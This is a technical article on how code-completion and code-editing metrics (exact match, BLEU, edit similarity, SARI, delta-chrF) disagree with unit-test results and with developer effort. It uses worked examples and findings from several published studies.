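SARI is an older measure for judging simplified text. It averages three numbers based on runs of one to four tokens: how well the model's additions agree with the reference's, how well the kept parts agree, and what share of the model's deletions were right. In the `average` example, the five tokens of `return sum(values)` occur in all three texts, so they are removed before scoring. If the model wrote `// len(values)` where the reference has `/ len(values)`, only those two pieces are compared, and the other thousand characters have no effect. A model that changes nothing scores 0, whereas SARI without the removal would give it up to a third of the full score for keeping the shared text.

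(The paper abbreviates Excision Score to "ES" as well, and calls ordinary edit similarity "NES". Anyone comparing tables of results from different papers needs to check which is meant.)

To test the score, the researchers asked nine language models to fix 984 buggy pieces of code in six programming languages, three times each. They ran the tests for every answer, then calculated the correlation between passing and each metric. In a second run they put the same 2,000 to 3,000 random characters in front of the original, the reference and the answer. This changed nothing about whether the fix worked, but the required edit shrank from about 5% of the text to 0.5%. The table shows the 95% ranges of the correlations:

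| Metric | Original code | With shared text added |
|---|---|---|
| Excision Score (on tokens) | 0.636–0.651 | unchanged |
| SARI | 0.564–0.580 | 0.541–0.558 |
| BLEU | 0.505–0.520 | 0.439–0.451 |
| ChrF | 0.480–0.494 | 0.431–0.444 |
| Edit similarity | 0.505–0.520 | 0.391–0.403 |

Edit similarity's correlation started level with BLEU's and fell the most as the shared text grew. It fell because the differences between good and bad edits became tiny compared with the variation in text length. Stretching the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 wouldn't help, since applying the same linear formula to every score doesn't change a correlation.

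On a second dataset, made up of Python programs where the required edit averaged 21% of the code, the metrics didn't differ significantly. The correction therefore matters mostly for small edits in large windows. Even the best correlation, 0.643, explains less than half of the variation in whether code passes its tests, so Excision Score is only a rough substitute for running the code.

The code editor Zed had the same problem with Zeta, its model for predicting a developer's next edit. According to Zed's *how we developed zeta2*, the model rewrites a snippet around the cursor instead of filling a gap, which lets it suggest changes in several places. Syvokon, in *zeta2*, the code change that introduced a new score for it, adapted ChrF to edits. The adapted version, delta-chrF, compares only what each edit changed:

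1. It takes the original text, the expected text and the model's text, and counts every run of one to six characters in each.
2. It subtracts the original's counts from the expected text's counts, which gives the runs that the right edit adds or removes. It does the same for the model's text.
3. It compares the two lists of changes. Precision is the share of the model's changes that were expected, and recall is the share of the expected changes that the model made. A deleted run counts as an item of its own, so failing to delete something lowers recall.
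4. It averages precision and recall over the six lengths and combines them into one score from 0 to 100.

In one of the code's tests, the original line is `let x = 42;`, the expected line is `let x = 100;`, and the model writes `let x = 99;`. Counting single characters and ignoring spaces, the correct edit makes five changes, removing a 4 and a 2 and adding a 1 and two 0s. The model's edit makes four changes, removing the 4 and the 2 and adding two 9s. Only the two removals match, so precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/5. With all six sequence lengths included, the score is about 44. The test requires a score between 40 and 60 because the model found the right place but put in the wrong text.

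Edit similarity gives `let x = 99;` a score of 0.75 against the expected line. It also gives 0.75 to `let x = 42;`, the original line, which the model left unchanged. Delta-chrF gives the unchanged line 0.

The last step contains a setting that matters a great deal. The formula for combining precision $P$ and recall $R$ is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

and $\beta$ decides which of them counts more. In one version of *metrics.rs*, the file in Zed's code that calculates the score, $\beta$ is 2, which favours recall and forgives extra changes. In another version of *metrics.rs*, it is 0.5, which favours precision and penalises a model for touching code it should have left alone. An edit with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 scores 78 under the first setting and 55 under the second. The versions also differ in whether they ignore spaces or squeeze them together,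 so two delta-chrF figures aren't necessarily on the same scale.

Zed used the score to choose a base model for the second version of its small model. Seed-Coder-8B reached 80.61 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 78.36 on the same training data. Zed trained the small model to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model from Anthropic, so the score measures how closely its edits match the larger model's, not code written by a programmer. Out of 5,000 examples, staff looked at the cases where the two models differed most and found that most of the small model's predictions were reasonable alternatives. They then generated three answers from the large model for every example and compared the small model with all three.

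## Where the scores disagree about the same suggestions

This table shows the scores for the six `average` suggestions. Exact match compares tokens, and BLEU has no smoothing. MRR has no column because it needs a ranked list, but it equals exact match when an editor shows only one suggestion.

| Suggestion | EM | BLEU | ES | When the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `return sum(values) / len(values)` | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Correct |
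| 2. `return sum(values)/len(values)` | 1 | 1.000 | 0.938 | Correct |
| 3. `return sum(values) / len(value)` | 0 | 0.783 | 0.969 | Crashes |
| 4. `return sum(values) // len(values)` | 0 | 0.658 | 0.970 | Rounds the average down |
| 5. `return mean(values)` | 0 | 0 | 0.563 | Correct if the file imports `mean` |
| 6. `return sum(values)` | 0 | 0.368 | 0.563 | Returns the total |

On these six lines, edit similarity doesn't separate working code from broken code. If `mean` is available, the three working lines average 0.833 on edit similarity and the three broken ones average 0.834. BLEU does slightly better, averaging 0.667 for the working lines and 0.603 for the broken ones. These six are deliberately awkward cases, so the averages don't indicate how often a real model would produce such lines.

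Exact match gives Suggestions 3 to 6 a score of 0. A developer would probably prefer Suggestion 5, which works, to Suggestion 3, which crashes, and Suggestion 3 to Suggestion 4, because a crash is easier to notice than a wrong result. None of the scores ranks the three in that order.

### What splits each pair of scores

Exact match and edit similarity can't rank two suggestions for the same completion in opposite orders. Edit similarity is 1 only when the suggestion is identical to the reference, so a matching suggestion gets the top score on both, provided the tester cleans up the text the same way for each. The scores differ only on suggestions that don't match, which all get 0 on exact match but can get partial credit on edit similarity.

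*RepoShapley* (Huo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to choose which code from other files it should read before completing a gap. The training examples came from trying several sets of code snippets and keeping the set whose output had the highest edit similarity, with exact match to break ties. If both scores use the same clean-up, exact match can never break a tie, because two outputs with equal edit similarity either both match the reference or both differ from it.

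Each pair of scores has a typical case where the two disagree. For a ranked list, exact match, BLEU and edit similarity apply only to the first suggestion.

| Scores | Case that splits them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EM and ES | Suggestion 4, with one extra character | EM 0, ES 0.970 |
| EM and BLEU | Suggestion 3, with one wrong name near the end | EM 0, BLEU 0.783 |
| BLEU and ES | Suggestion 4, with one wrong token in the middle | BLEU 0.658, ES 0.970 |
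| MRR and EM | A list with Suggestion 6 first and the reference second | MRR 0.5, EM 0 |
| MRR and ES | A list with Suggestion 3 first and the reference missing | MRR 0, ES 0.969 |
| MRR and BLEU | A list with Suggestion 5 first and the reference second | MRR 0.5, BLEU 0 |

BLEU and edit similarity can also rank two wrong suggestions in opposite orders. The line `return len(values) / sum(values)` swaps the numerator and denominator. It scores higher than Suggestion 4 on BLEU (0.676) but much lower on edit similarity (0.813). BLEU counts a matching run of tokens wherever it occurs in the suggestion, whereas edit similarity counts matching characters only if they come in the same order as in the reference. Code with the right pieces in a different order therefore loses more on edit similarity.

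In Jin and Hamdaqa's test on 289 blocks of Java, Claude-3.5-haiku and GPT-4o were almost level on BLEU but far apart on edit similarity, at 24.0% and 36.7%. Edit similarity better reflected the models' performance, since GPT-4o produced almost twice as many passing blocks. Statement order may be part of the reason for the split, because these blocks mostly copy fields from one object to another and the order usually doesn't matter. Jin and Hamdaqa themselves cite Claude-3.5-haiku's weaker instruction following.

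Edit similarity did worse at the top of the same ranking. Llama-3.1-405b had the highest edit similarity, 42.7%, but Gemini-pro-1.5, at 36.9%, produced more passing blocks. Across all six models, the rank correlation with passing is 0.37 for edit similarity and 0.14 for BLEU, but six models are too few to conclude that edit similarity predicts passing better.

### A few perfect lines against many near misses

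Exact match and edit similarity can't reverse on one suggestion, but their averages can. If $a$ is exact-match accuracy and $m$ is the average edit similarity of the suggestions that didn't match, then

$$\text{average ES} = a + (1 - a)\,m$$

Suppose Model P exactly matches four lines out of ten and writes something unrelated for the rest, with an edit similarity of 0.2. Its average edit similarity is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Model Q exactly matches only one line, but its misses have an edit similarity of 0.7, so its average is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. P is better for someone who accepts only perfect suggestions, but Q may be better for someone willing to fix imperfect ones.

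In a real example, Liu and colleagues tested Code Llama-7B, a 2023 model, on M2RC-Eval, their 18-language benchmark. They ran it once with only the current file and once with similar code retrieved from other files in the project. The last column uses the formula above.

| Test cases | Retrieved code | EM | ES | Average ES of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# | No | 19.6% | 52.6% | 41.0% |
| C# | Yes | 22.9% | 48.9% | 33.7% |
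| C++ | No | 21.8% | 51.1% | 37.5% |
| C++ | Yes | 23.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |
| All 18 languages | No | 19.4% | 50.3% | 38.3% |
| All 18 languages | Yes | 20.2% | 46.1% | 32.5% |

With retrieved code, the model got a few more answers exactly right, but its other answers moved further from the reference. The same happened with the two other models in the test. StarCoder-7B's average exact match rose from 21.0% to 24.1%, while its edit similarity fell from 52.0% to 50.0%. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B's exact match rose from 22.6% to 25.1%, while its edit similarity fell from 54.7% to 51.7%.

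Liu and colleagues conclude that code from other files is highly effective. The exact-match figures support this, but edit similarity fell with retrieval, and the paper doesn't discuss the fall. It also reports CodeBLEU for StarCoder-7B in ten of the languages, where retrieval raised the average from 48.7 to 50.9. In C++, retrieval raised StarCoder's exact match and CodeBLEU but lowered its edit similarity.

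One possible explanation is that the model copied more from the retrieved code. Copying produced an exact match when that code contained the right answer, but otherwise the model may have written something longer and less relevant than it would have without retrieval. Exact match doesn't change when a miss gets worse, so it would reflect only the gains. Testing this would require the outputs, or at least their lengths.

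The gains in single languages are also small. Each language has 500 test cases, so the C++ gain of 1.4 points is seven cases. Wang and colleagues check such gains with McNemar's test, which counts only the cases that one version of a system gets right and the other gets wrong. If retrieval had fixed 20 C++ cases and broken 13, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. In the M2RC-Eval results, some figures for other languages are identical for two models, which suggests a copying mistake. The fall in edit similarity is larger and appears in all three averages, so it is probably real.

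Retrieval can also raise both scores. When Zhang and colleagues added retrieved code to GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompts for completing Python lines, exact match rose from 40.56% to 55.31% and edit similarity from 65.06% to 74.38%. If each exact match counts as 100% similar, the misses averaged 43% similarity with retrieval and 41% without, so they were about as close as before.

### One wrong name, or one bracket too many

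*Delulu*, the 2026 benchmark that runs completed code, also reports exact match, edit similarity and CodeBLEU for the same outputs. Its researchers took completions from public code in seven languages and had Claude Sonnet write a false version of each, changing one thing, such as a method or package name, to something plausible that doesn't exist. They kept a pair only if the file ran with the real completion and failed with the false one.

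The real completions average 15.8 tokens, so an incorrect version can differ by only one token and still break the program. Exact match correctly gives it 0, while BLEU and edit similarity give it high scores.

The benchmark has 1,951 such pairs. *Delulu* tested eleven models on them, and a completion passed if the finished file compiled and ran without an error. There are no unit tests, so code like Suggestion 4 would pass. These are five of the results:

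| Model | EM | ES | CodeBLEU | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 46.2% | 71.6% | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 47.3% | 70.1% | 47.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2% | 62.5% | 47.2% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 22.8% | 62.5% | 36.0% | 43.6% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 9.7% | 59.6% | 44.5% | 19.3% |

CodeLlama-13B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on exact match but loses on every other score, including the pass rate, where it trails by almost ten points. A completion that matches the reference always runs, so subtracting a model's exact match from its pass rate gives roughly the share of its completions that ran without matching, about 35% for the Qwen model and 25% for CodeLlama. Some of those completions may still do the wrong thing. The shares are approximate because the pass rate counts each of the 950 distinct gaps once while the other scores count some gaps several times,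 but this changes pass rates by less than two points.

The two smaller Qwen models have the same edit similarity, 62.5%, although one passes 71.1% of the time and the other 43.6%. Their exact match scores differ clearly.

The scores disagree most about StarCoder2-7B. It is only about three points behind Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on edit similarity and CodeBLEU, but 30 points behind on exact match and 52 behind on pass rate. It also scores higher on CodeBLEU than the smallest Qwen model, which passes more than twice as often. The paper attributes the disagreement to StarCoder2 often writing past the end of the gap. The Qwen models tested were further trained to follow instructions, which seems to have taught them where to stop.

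A little extra code can break a program when there is code after the gap. Suppose the hidden part of the `average` line is `len(values`, and the closing bracket is already after the cursor. A model that writes `len(values)` produces two closing brackets, and Python rejects the whole file. Exact match is 0, but edit similarity is 0.909. For a right answer of $r$ characters followed by $k$ extra ones, edit similarity is $r/(r+k)$. Extra code as long as the answer halves the score, so edit similarity stays high only when the extra code is short relative to the answer.

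*Delulu* also has a score meant to catch invented names directly, the share of outputs whose text is closer to the false completion than to the real one. StarCoder2-15B has the best (lowest) score of the eleven models, 0.7%, but passes only 37.2% of the time. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passes 84.5% of the time but scores slightly worse, at 1.0%. Because the score depends on text similarity, it misses outputs that resemble the real completion but fail for another reason.

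Despite these reversals, all the scores separate the strong models from the weak ones. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation with the pass rate is 0.94 for edit similarity, 0.89 for exact match and 0.87 for CodeBLEU. The reversals mostly involve models that are close on at least one score.

Huo and colleagues report a similar near-tie on whole function bodies, which they score with unit tests and edit similarity. Without code from other files, CodeLlama-13B passed 26.31% of the functions and StarCoderBase-7B passed 25.62%, a difference of about three functions. But StarCoderBase-7B was more than five points ahead on edit similarity (52.71% to 47.14%). On single lines, CodeLlama-13B was ahead on exact match (53.81% to 51.62%) and slightly behind on edit similarity (74.84% to 75.51%).

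### How trimming the output changes the disagreement

Whether extra code lowers the score also depends on how the tester trims the output. Wang and colleagues compare only the first line that isn't a comment, so extra lines after it don't affect the score. *Delulu* requires every byte to match, but first cuts the output of the CodeLlama and StarCoder2 models to the same number of lines as the reference. The larger Qwen models had to stop on their own. The trimming may have raised CodeLlama-13B's exact match score, and an editor couldn't do the same because it has no reference to trim to.

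Trimming can also turn a correct suggestion into a failure. *From Output to Evaluation* (2025), a study of fill-in-the-middle tests, criticises rules that cut the output to the reference's length because a valid alternative may take more lines. For the `average` function, a model might write:

```python
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

Suppose the reference is one line and the model suggests two, `total = sum(values)` and then `return total`. The full suggestion passes a unit test. If a tester cuts it to the reference's length, only the first line remains, so the function returns nothing and the test fails. Exact match is 0 in both cases. A published disagreement between exact match and the pass rate can therefore shrink or grow with the trimming rule, even though the model's output hasn't changed.

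### Copying the question

The most extreme reversals come from tasks other than completion. CodeXGLUE, the 2021 benchmark collection by Lu and colleagues, includes a code repair task in which a model receives a buggy Java method and has to return the corrected one. As a baseline, they also scored the buggy method itself, returned unchanged. The short methods have up to 50 tokens and the longer ones have 51 to 100. The three trained models are now historical: an LSTM (an older kind of neural network), a Transformer (the design behind current language models) and CodeBERT, a Transformer pretrained on code.

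| Answer | BLEU, short methods | EM, short methods | BLEU, longer methods | EM, longer methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code, unchanged | 78.06 | 0% | 90.91 | 0% |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 10.0% | 72.08 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7% | 89.25 | 3.7% |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% | 91.07 | 5.2% |

On the short methods, leaving the buggy method unchanged scores higher on BLEU than all three trained models. On the longer ones, it scores higher than two of them and comes within 0.16 points of CodeBERT. Its exact match is 0, because the buggy method never equals the corrected one.

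This happens because a failed repair usually changes something. A model that edits the wrong place loses the n-grams it changed and doesn't gain the ones it needed, so it ends up further from the reference than the original bug was. If each of CodeBERT's perfect repairs counts as 100, its other answers on the short methods average about 73, compared with 78.06 for changing nothing. (This is approximate, because BLEU isn't always a plain average over cases.)

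Exact match gives the right order here, but it correlated poorly with passing unit tests when Gruzinov and colleagues evaluated scores for edited code. They therefore left it out of their main comparison.

CodeXGLUE's text-to-code task, in which a model writes a whole Java method from a description, shows a milder reversal. GPT-2, a general language model from 2019 fine-tuned for this task, exactly matched 17.35% of the 2,000 references, while an earlier system that used 200 common code patterns matched 12.20%. However, the earlier system had the higher BLEU score, at 26.60 compared with 25.37 for GPT-2.

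The exact-match gap is 103 methods, too large to put down to chance. The BLEU gap is 1.23 points, and Evtikhiev and Sokolov's comparison with human graders suggests that a gap this small means very little. Like Model P, GPT-2 probably got more methods exactly right but did worse on the ones it missed. The earlier system used common patterns, so even its wrong answers would contain some n-grams that many Java methods share.

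### A combined score that leaves out exact match

A benchmark that publishes several scores often combines them into one for its ranking. CodeXGLUE's headline score is exact match for code repair and CodeBLEU for text-to-code. Under exact match, the unchanged buggy code gets 0.

The completion score leaves exact match out and averages next-token accuracy with edit similarity. The best model in 2021, CodeGPT-adapted, had these scores:

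| Dataset | Next-token accuracy | Line ES | Line EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 75.11 | 69.84 | 39.65 |
| Java | 77.13 | 63.03 | 26.43 |

Its overall score is (75.11 + 69.84 + 77.13 + 63.03) / 4 = 71.28.

In the 2021 results this made no difference, because exact match and edit similarity ranked all five completion models in the same order in both languages. But suppose a new model has the same next-token accuracy and matches 1,000 more of the 10,000 Python lines, raising its exact match from 39.65% to 49.65%. Suppose also that its misses are less similar to the correct lines, with an average edit similarity of 32% instead of 50%, which is about the level of Code Llama's misses with retrieved code in M2RC-Eval. Its edit similarity on Python then falls from 69.84% to 65.84%, and its overall score falls to 70.28. That is below the ordinary CodeGPT's overall score of 70.65, even though CodeGPT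 matches only 39.11% of the Python lines.

Exact matches affect average edit similarity indirectly, since each one counts as 100% in the average. But turning one suggestion with 50% similarity into an exact match raises the average by the same amount as improving two suggestions from 50% to 75%. The first change gives the developer a line they can accept as is, while the second gives them two lines that still need editing.

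*ExecRepoBench* (2024), a completion benchmark with about 1,200 test cases from 50 active Python projects, reports edit similarity and the unit-test pass rate separately, so a reader can see when one rises and the other falls.

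## Whether edit similarity tracks the effort developers report

The IntelliCode Compose and CodeXGLUE papers defended edit similarity as a measure of effort because the fewer characters a developer has to change, the less work a wrong suggestion causes. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) tested that claim by asking programmers how much work a piece of AI-written code would need and comparing their answers with the automatic scores.

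### Ratings from 46 programmers

The code came from HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises with unit tests. Five models of the time wrote the solutions: two sizes of CodeGen and three versions of OpenAI's Codex. For each exercise, a participant saw the description, the unit tests, the reference solution and one model's solution, and answered three questions on five-point scales:

1. Accuracy: do the two solutions do the same thing? At this point participants didn't know which one a model had written.
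2. Value: how useful would the model's solution be as a starting point?
3. Effort: how much work would it take to turn it into a correct solution similar to the programmer's? A 5 meant no effort, so a high rating is good on all three scales.

The researchers recruited 49 professional programmers from a large technology company and dropped three who had answered unusually fast and had done worse than chance at judging accuracy. The remaining 46 gave 552 ratings of 290 solutions.

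For the strongest model, edit similarity and the unit tests agreed on about 70% of the exercises, meaning that the code either passed and resembled the reference or failed and didn't. To see more disagreements than a random sample would include, the researchers chose 20 exercises where this model's solution passed but had low edit similarity, 20 where it failed but had high edit similarity, and 20 where the two measures agreed.

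| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rated value and rated effort | 0.94 |
| Rated value and rated accuracy | 0.87 |
| Rated effort and passing the unit tests | 0.62 |
| Rated effort and edit similarity | 0.48 |
| Rated value and passing the unit tests | 0.62 |
| Rated value and edit similarity | 0.48 |

Programmers valued code that looked easy to fix more consistently than code they thought was accurate. The questionnaire probably accounts for some of the 0.94 correlation between effort and value, since participants rated effort straight after value and on the same kind of scale. Still, effort does seem to matter a great deal, which supports half of the case for edit similarity.

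Edit similarity had a correlation of 0.48 with rated effort, so it accounts for about 23% of the variation. BLEU had the weakest correlation, at 0.36. Passing the unit tests tracked effort better than edit similarity did. This surprised the researchers, because edit similarity measures the changes needed to reach the reference and unit tests don't. The likely reason is code like Suggestion 5, `return mean(values)`, which needs no fixing if it works but has an edit similarity of only 0.563.

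The sampling probably made edit similarity look worse than it would on ordinary output. Two thirds of the exercises were chosen because edit similarity and the tests had disagreed for at least one model. In a random sample, code with high edit similarity would pass more often and get better effort ratings.

### Adding edit similarity to the test result

Of the 77 solutions that passed their tests, only two had an average value rating below 3 ("somewhat useful"). Failing was a much weaker sign of how developers would rate the code, since 90 of the 213 solutions that failed (42%) were still rated 3 or higher. In the paper's example, a function that counts even and odd numbers fails its tests, but taking the absolute value of the input fixes it. The 42% is probably higher than a random sample would give, because the researchers deliberately included failures that looked like the reference.

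Among the solutions that failed, those with below-median edit similarity tended to be rated low in value, while ratings for the rest were spread fairly evenly across the scale. Low edit similarity on failing code is therefore a useful warning that programmers may not want it, but high similarity doesn't help much in predicting whether they would.

Dibia and colleagues combined the two measures:

$$\text{combined score} = \min(1,\ \text{pass} + \text{ES})$$

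"Pass" is 1 if the code passes its unit tests and 0 if it fails. The combined score is 1 for working code, however it is written, and equals the edit similarity for failing code. It had a correlation of 0.70 with rated value, compared with 0.61 or 0.62 for passing alone (the paper gives both figures).

If a model passes a share $p$ of the cases and its failures have an average edit similarity of $f$, its average combined score is $p + (1-p)f$. Average edit similarity has the same formula, but with exact match in place of passing.

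If the file imports `mean` and the tests catch the rounding bug, the six `average` suggestions get combined scores of 1, 1, 0.969, 0.970, 1 and 0.563. The three working lines now rank highest, which they didn't under any of the usual scores. But Suggestion 4 is only 0.03 behind them, and it would score 1 if the tests missed its bug.

The study by Dibia and colleagues supports using edit similarity as extra information about code that fails, or as a fallback when nobody can run the code, but not as a measurement of effort. They recommend the combined score for choosing which model to deploy and the two separate scores for finding out what is wrong with a model. They also call for better ways to measure effort.

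### What the ratings can't show

The participants judged whole functions, not single lines inside a large project. A ten-line function can go wrong in many more ways than a line, and there are more ways to write it, so the correlation for line completion could be higher or lower than 0.48. The models are also old, and only 27% of their solutions passed. A current model would pass far more of these exercises, leaving fewer failures to rank by edit similarity.

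A more serious limitation is that participants could see the correct solution, whereas a developer at work has only the suggestion and has to work out whether it is right. Seeing the solution removed much of the effort of finding the mistake, so participants mostly reported the effort of fixing it.

The effort was also self-reported rather than timed, and other work suggests that the two can differ. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people short coding tasks with help from one of several models or from none. People without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, and those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. But participants who received suggestions in the editor rated the larger model less helpful than the smaller one, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.19. The times combine results from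 editor suggestions and a chat window, and the 64-second saving could be due to chance (p = 0.12), so this evidence is only suggestive.

*Evolving with AI* (2026) compared a survey with logs from programming editors. Half of the survey participants believed AI tools hadn't changed how often they edited their code. In the logs, deletions by AI users rose by an average of 102 a month, against 7.6 for people who didn't use AI. The deletions include all kinds of code, so they don't measure repairs to suggestions. Still, the comparison suggests that people are poor at noticing changes in their own editing.

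### One character, two very different repairs

Suggestions 3 and 4 are each one character away from the reference, but Suggestion 3 crashes, which makes its mistake easy to find. The error message contains the name `value`, and many editors would underline it before the line runs. Finding the extra slash in Suggestion 4, `return sum(values) // len(values)`, takes more effort than deleting it, because the developer has to read the line closely or notice later that an average is wrong and trace it back.

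People often miss errors like this. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 participants, mostly students, to check and repair Java code from Copilot while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Some of the 12 bugs were tiny, such as a constructor for a lion that set the colour of its feathers. Participants who knew an AI had written the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, and those who didn't know fixed 44.6%. Both groups knew their task was to find and fix problems, whereas a developer in the middle of typing isn't thinking about that.

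*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to everyday completion. An editor extension showed single-line suggestions to 55 students in a programming course and sometimes planted a wrong one, such as `count--` (subtract one) where the student needed `count++` (add one). These two have an edit similarity of 0.714. Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the planted errors, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of that correlation is expected, because somebody who accepts every suggestion also accepts the errors. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted somewhat fewer planted errors, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.26.

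Reading a suggestion takes time even when it is perfect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75% of the developers reported reading every line of AI-generated code. Screen recordings showed that the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They were using general AI tools, not only line completion.

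In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers solving tasks with Copilot and had each one watch the recording immediately afterwards and label their activity at every moment. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the session on average, more than any other activity, including writing new code (14.05%). Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%.

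Programmers did much of their checking after pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. They sometimes accepted one without really reading it, for instance to see it with the editor's normal colours or to let Copilot finish a longer piece first. For these suggestions, the time between seeing and accepting averaged 3.25 seconds. Including the later checking raised the average to 15.21 seconds, and edit similarity doesn't count any of this time. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

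### Timing and logging actual repairs

The most direct test would time developers as they repair suggestions and compare the times with edit distance. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (Devatine and Abraham, 2024) made a similar comparison for ordinary text, using existing recordings of five professional translators who had each corrected 1,047 segments machine-translated from English to Spanish. The table shows the range of correlations across the five translators. BLEU's correlations are negative because a higher BLEU score means less editing.

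| Score | Correlation with keystrokes | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| BLEU | −0.42 to −0.51 | −0.28 to −0.37 |

Levenshtein distance tracks typing well but time much less well, as one would expect if developers spend a good part of that time reading and deciding. It still tracks effort far better than BLEU does, which supports comparing characters rather than n-grams.

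These figures probably overstate how well edit similarity, as code researchers use it, tracks effort. The distance here isn't divided by length, and longer segments take longer to read and contain more to correct, so length alone would produce some correlation. The distance is also measured from the machine's text to the translator's own corrected version, whereas a completion test compares the suggestion with a reference that someone else wrote earlier, which may differ from the code this developer would have ended up with.

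*Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) handles that second problem manually. It uses Levenshtein distance to measure repair effort on HumanEval, but in 17 cases the model had tried a different method from the reference and got it wrong. For those, one researcher repaired the model's own attempt and measured the distance to the repaired version. For example, `return mean(value)`, a broken version of Suggestion 5, has an edit similarity of 0.531 with the `average` reference and 0.947 with `return mean(values)`. The second figure is the better estimate of the repair effort if the file imports `mean`, but someone has to write the nearest correct version for every failure.

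*From Guessing to Placeholding* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, is the largest source of timings for code completion. It analyses 3 million completions from real use. In 61% of cases the developer either edited the suggestion after accepting it, or rejected it and then wrote code that was more than 80% similar. The paper doesn't split the figure between the two, but the rejections are a problem for edit similarity, because a score above 0.8 would normally count as a near success.

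Their explanation is that correcting a wrong token has three costs, which are finding it, deleting it and moving the cursor there. They trained models to leave a visible blank at a position where they are unsure, so that the developer can jump to it with Tab and fill it in. If filling a blank costs $C_{PC}$ and correcting a wrong guess costs $C_{HC}$, a blank is cheaper on average whenever the probability of the model's best guess is below

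$$1 - \frac{C_{PC}}{C_{HC}}$$

If filling a blank takes half as much effort as correcting an error, the model should leave a blank whenever its best guess has less than a 50% chance of being right.

They then compared the two kinds of suggestion in live use, with 1.2 million interactions for an ordinary model and 0.6 million for one that could leave blanks:

| Average per completion | Ordinary suggestions | With blanks |
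|---|---|---|
| Time to read and edit | 3.28 seconds | 2.26 seconds |
| Cursor moves, including keystrokes | 4.89 | 3.06 |
| Length in tokens | 11.05 | 12.53 |

Developers spent 31% less time although the suggestions were slightly longer. A blank shows where the problem is, leaves nothing to delete and comes with a shortcut for reaching it, and the experiment can't separate these three effects. But it does show that the time a developer spends on the same missing code can depend on how the editor presents it. In the `average` line, a blank in place of the slash would give `return sum(values) ▢ len(values)`. Zhu and colleagues count a blank as one character, so this suggestion's edit similarity is 0.969, slightly below Suggestion 4's 0.970, although the developer sees exactly where code is missing.

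Despite this, they estimated cost in their own offline tests as 1 − edit similarity. They acknowledge that this may not reflect how serious an error is, and give a logic error and a missing bracket as examples.

Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed accepted suggestions over time. Their editor extension saved a copy of the file whenever the developer paused for a second. From these copies, they extracted 53,600 edits that 1,141 developers made to code from 20 models. Developers discarded 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the whole suggestion. When a developer's first edit only adjusted details, such as a variable name or a value, the next edit removed the suggestion 23% of the time.

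Developers usually kept either nearly all of an accepted suggestion or none of it. Edit similarity, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, fits this pattern poorly, because developers often throw away a half-right suggestion, so it doesn't save them half the work. The data cleaning may exaggerate the pattern, though. The researchers dropped any version of the code that had drifted too far from the original suggestion but kept complete removals, so heavy rewrites would be under-represented. They also logged only accepted suggestions and didn't measure how long each repair took.

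### Counting key presses

Counting key presses at least measures the typing a developer would do. For each of the six suggestions, the count includes one press for Tab to accept the suggestion, one for each arrow-key step, and one for each character typed or deleted. Typing the whole line by hand takes 32 presses.

| Suggestion | ES | Key presses to reach working code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `return sum(values) / len(values)` | 1.000 | 1 |
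| 2. `return sum(values)/len(values)` | 0.938 | 1 |
| 3. `return sum(values) / len(value)` | 0.969 | 3 |
| 4. `return sum(values) // len(values)` | 0.970 | 14 |
| 5. `return mean(values)`, with `mean` imported | 0.563 | 1 |
| 5. `return mean(values)`, without `mean` | 0.563 | 30 |
| 6. `return sum(values)` | 0.563 | 15 |

Three rows have the same edit similarity but need 1, 15 and 30 presses. Suggestions 3 and 4 now differ as well, because after Tab the cursor sits at the end of the line, one step from the missing `s` and twelve from the extra slash. These counts depend on habits, since a developer who clicks with the mouse or jumps a word at a time would fix Suggestion 4 in a few actions. The 14 presses for that suggestion also leave out the time it takes to notice the slash. The keystroke-level model, a 1980 method for predicting how long a computer task takes, includes time for mental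 steps as well as typing.

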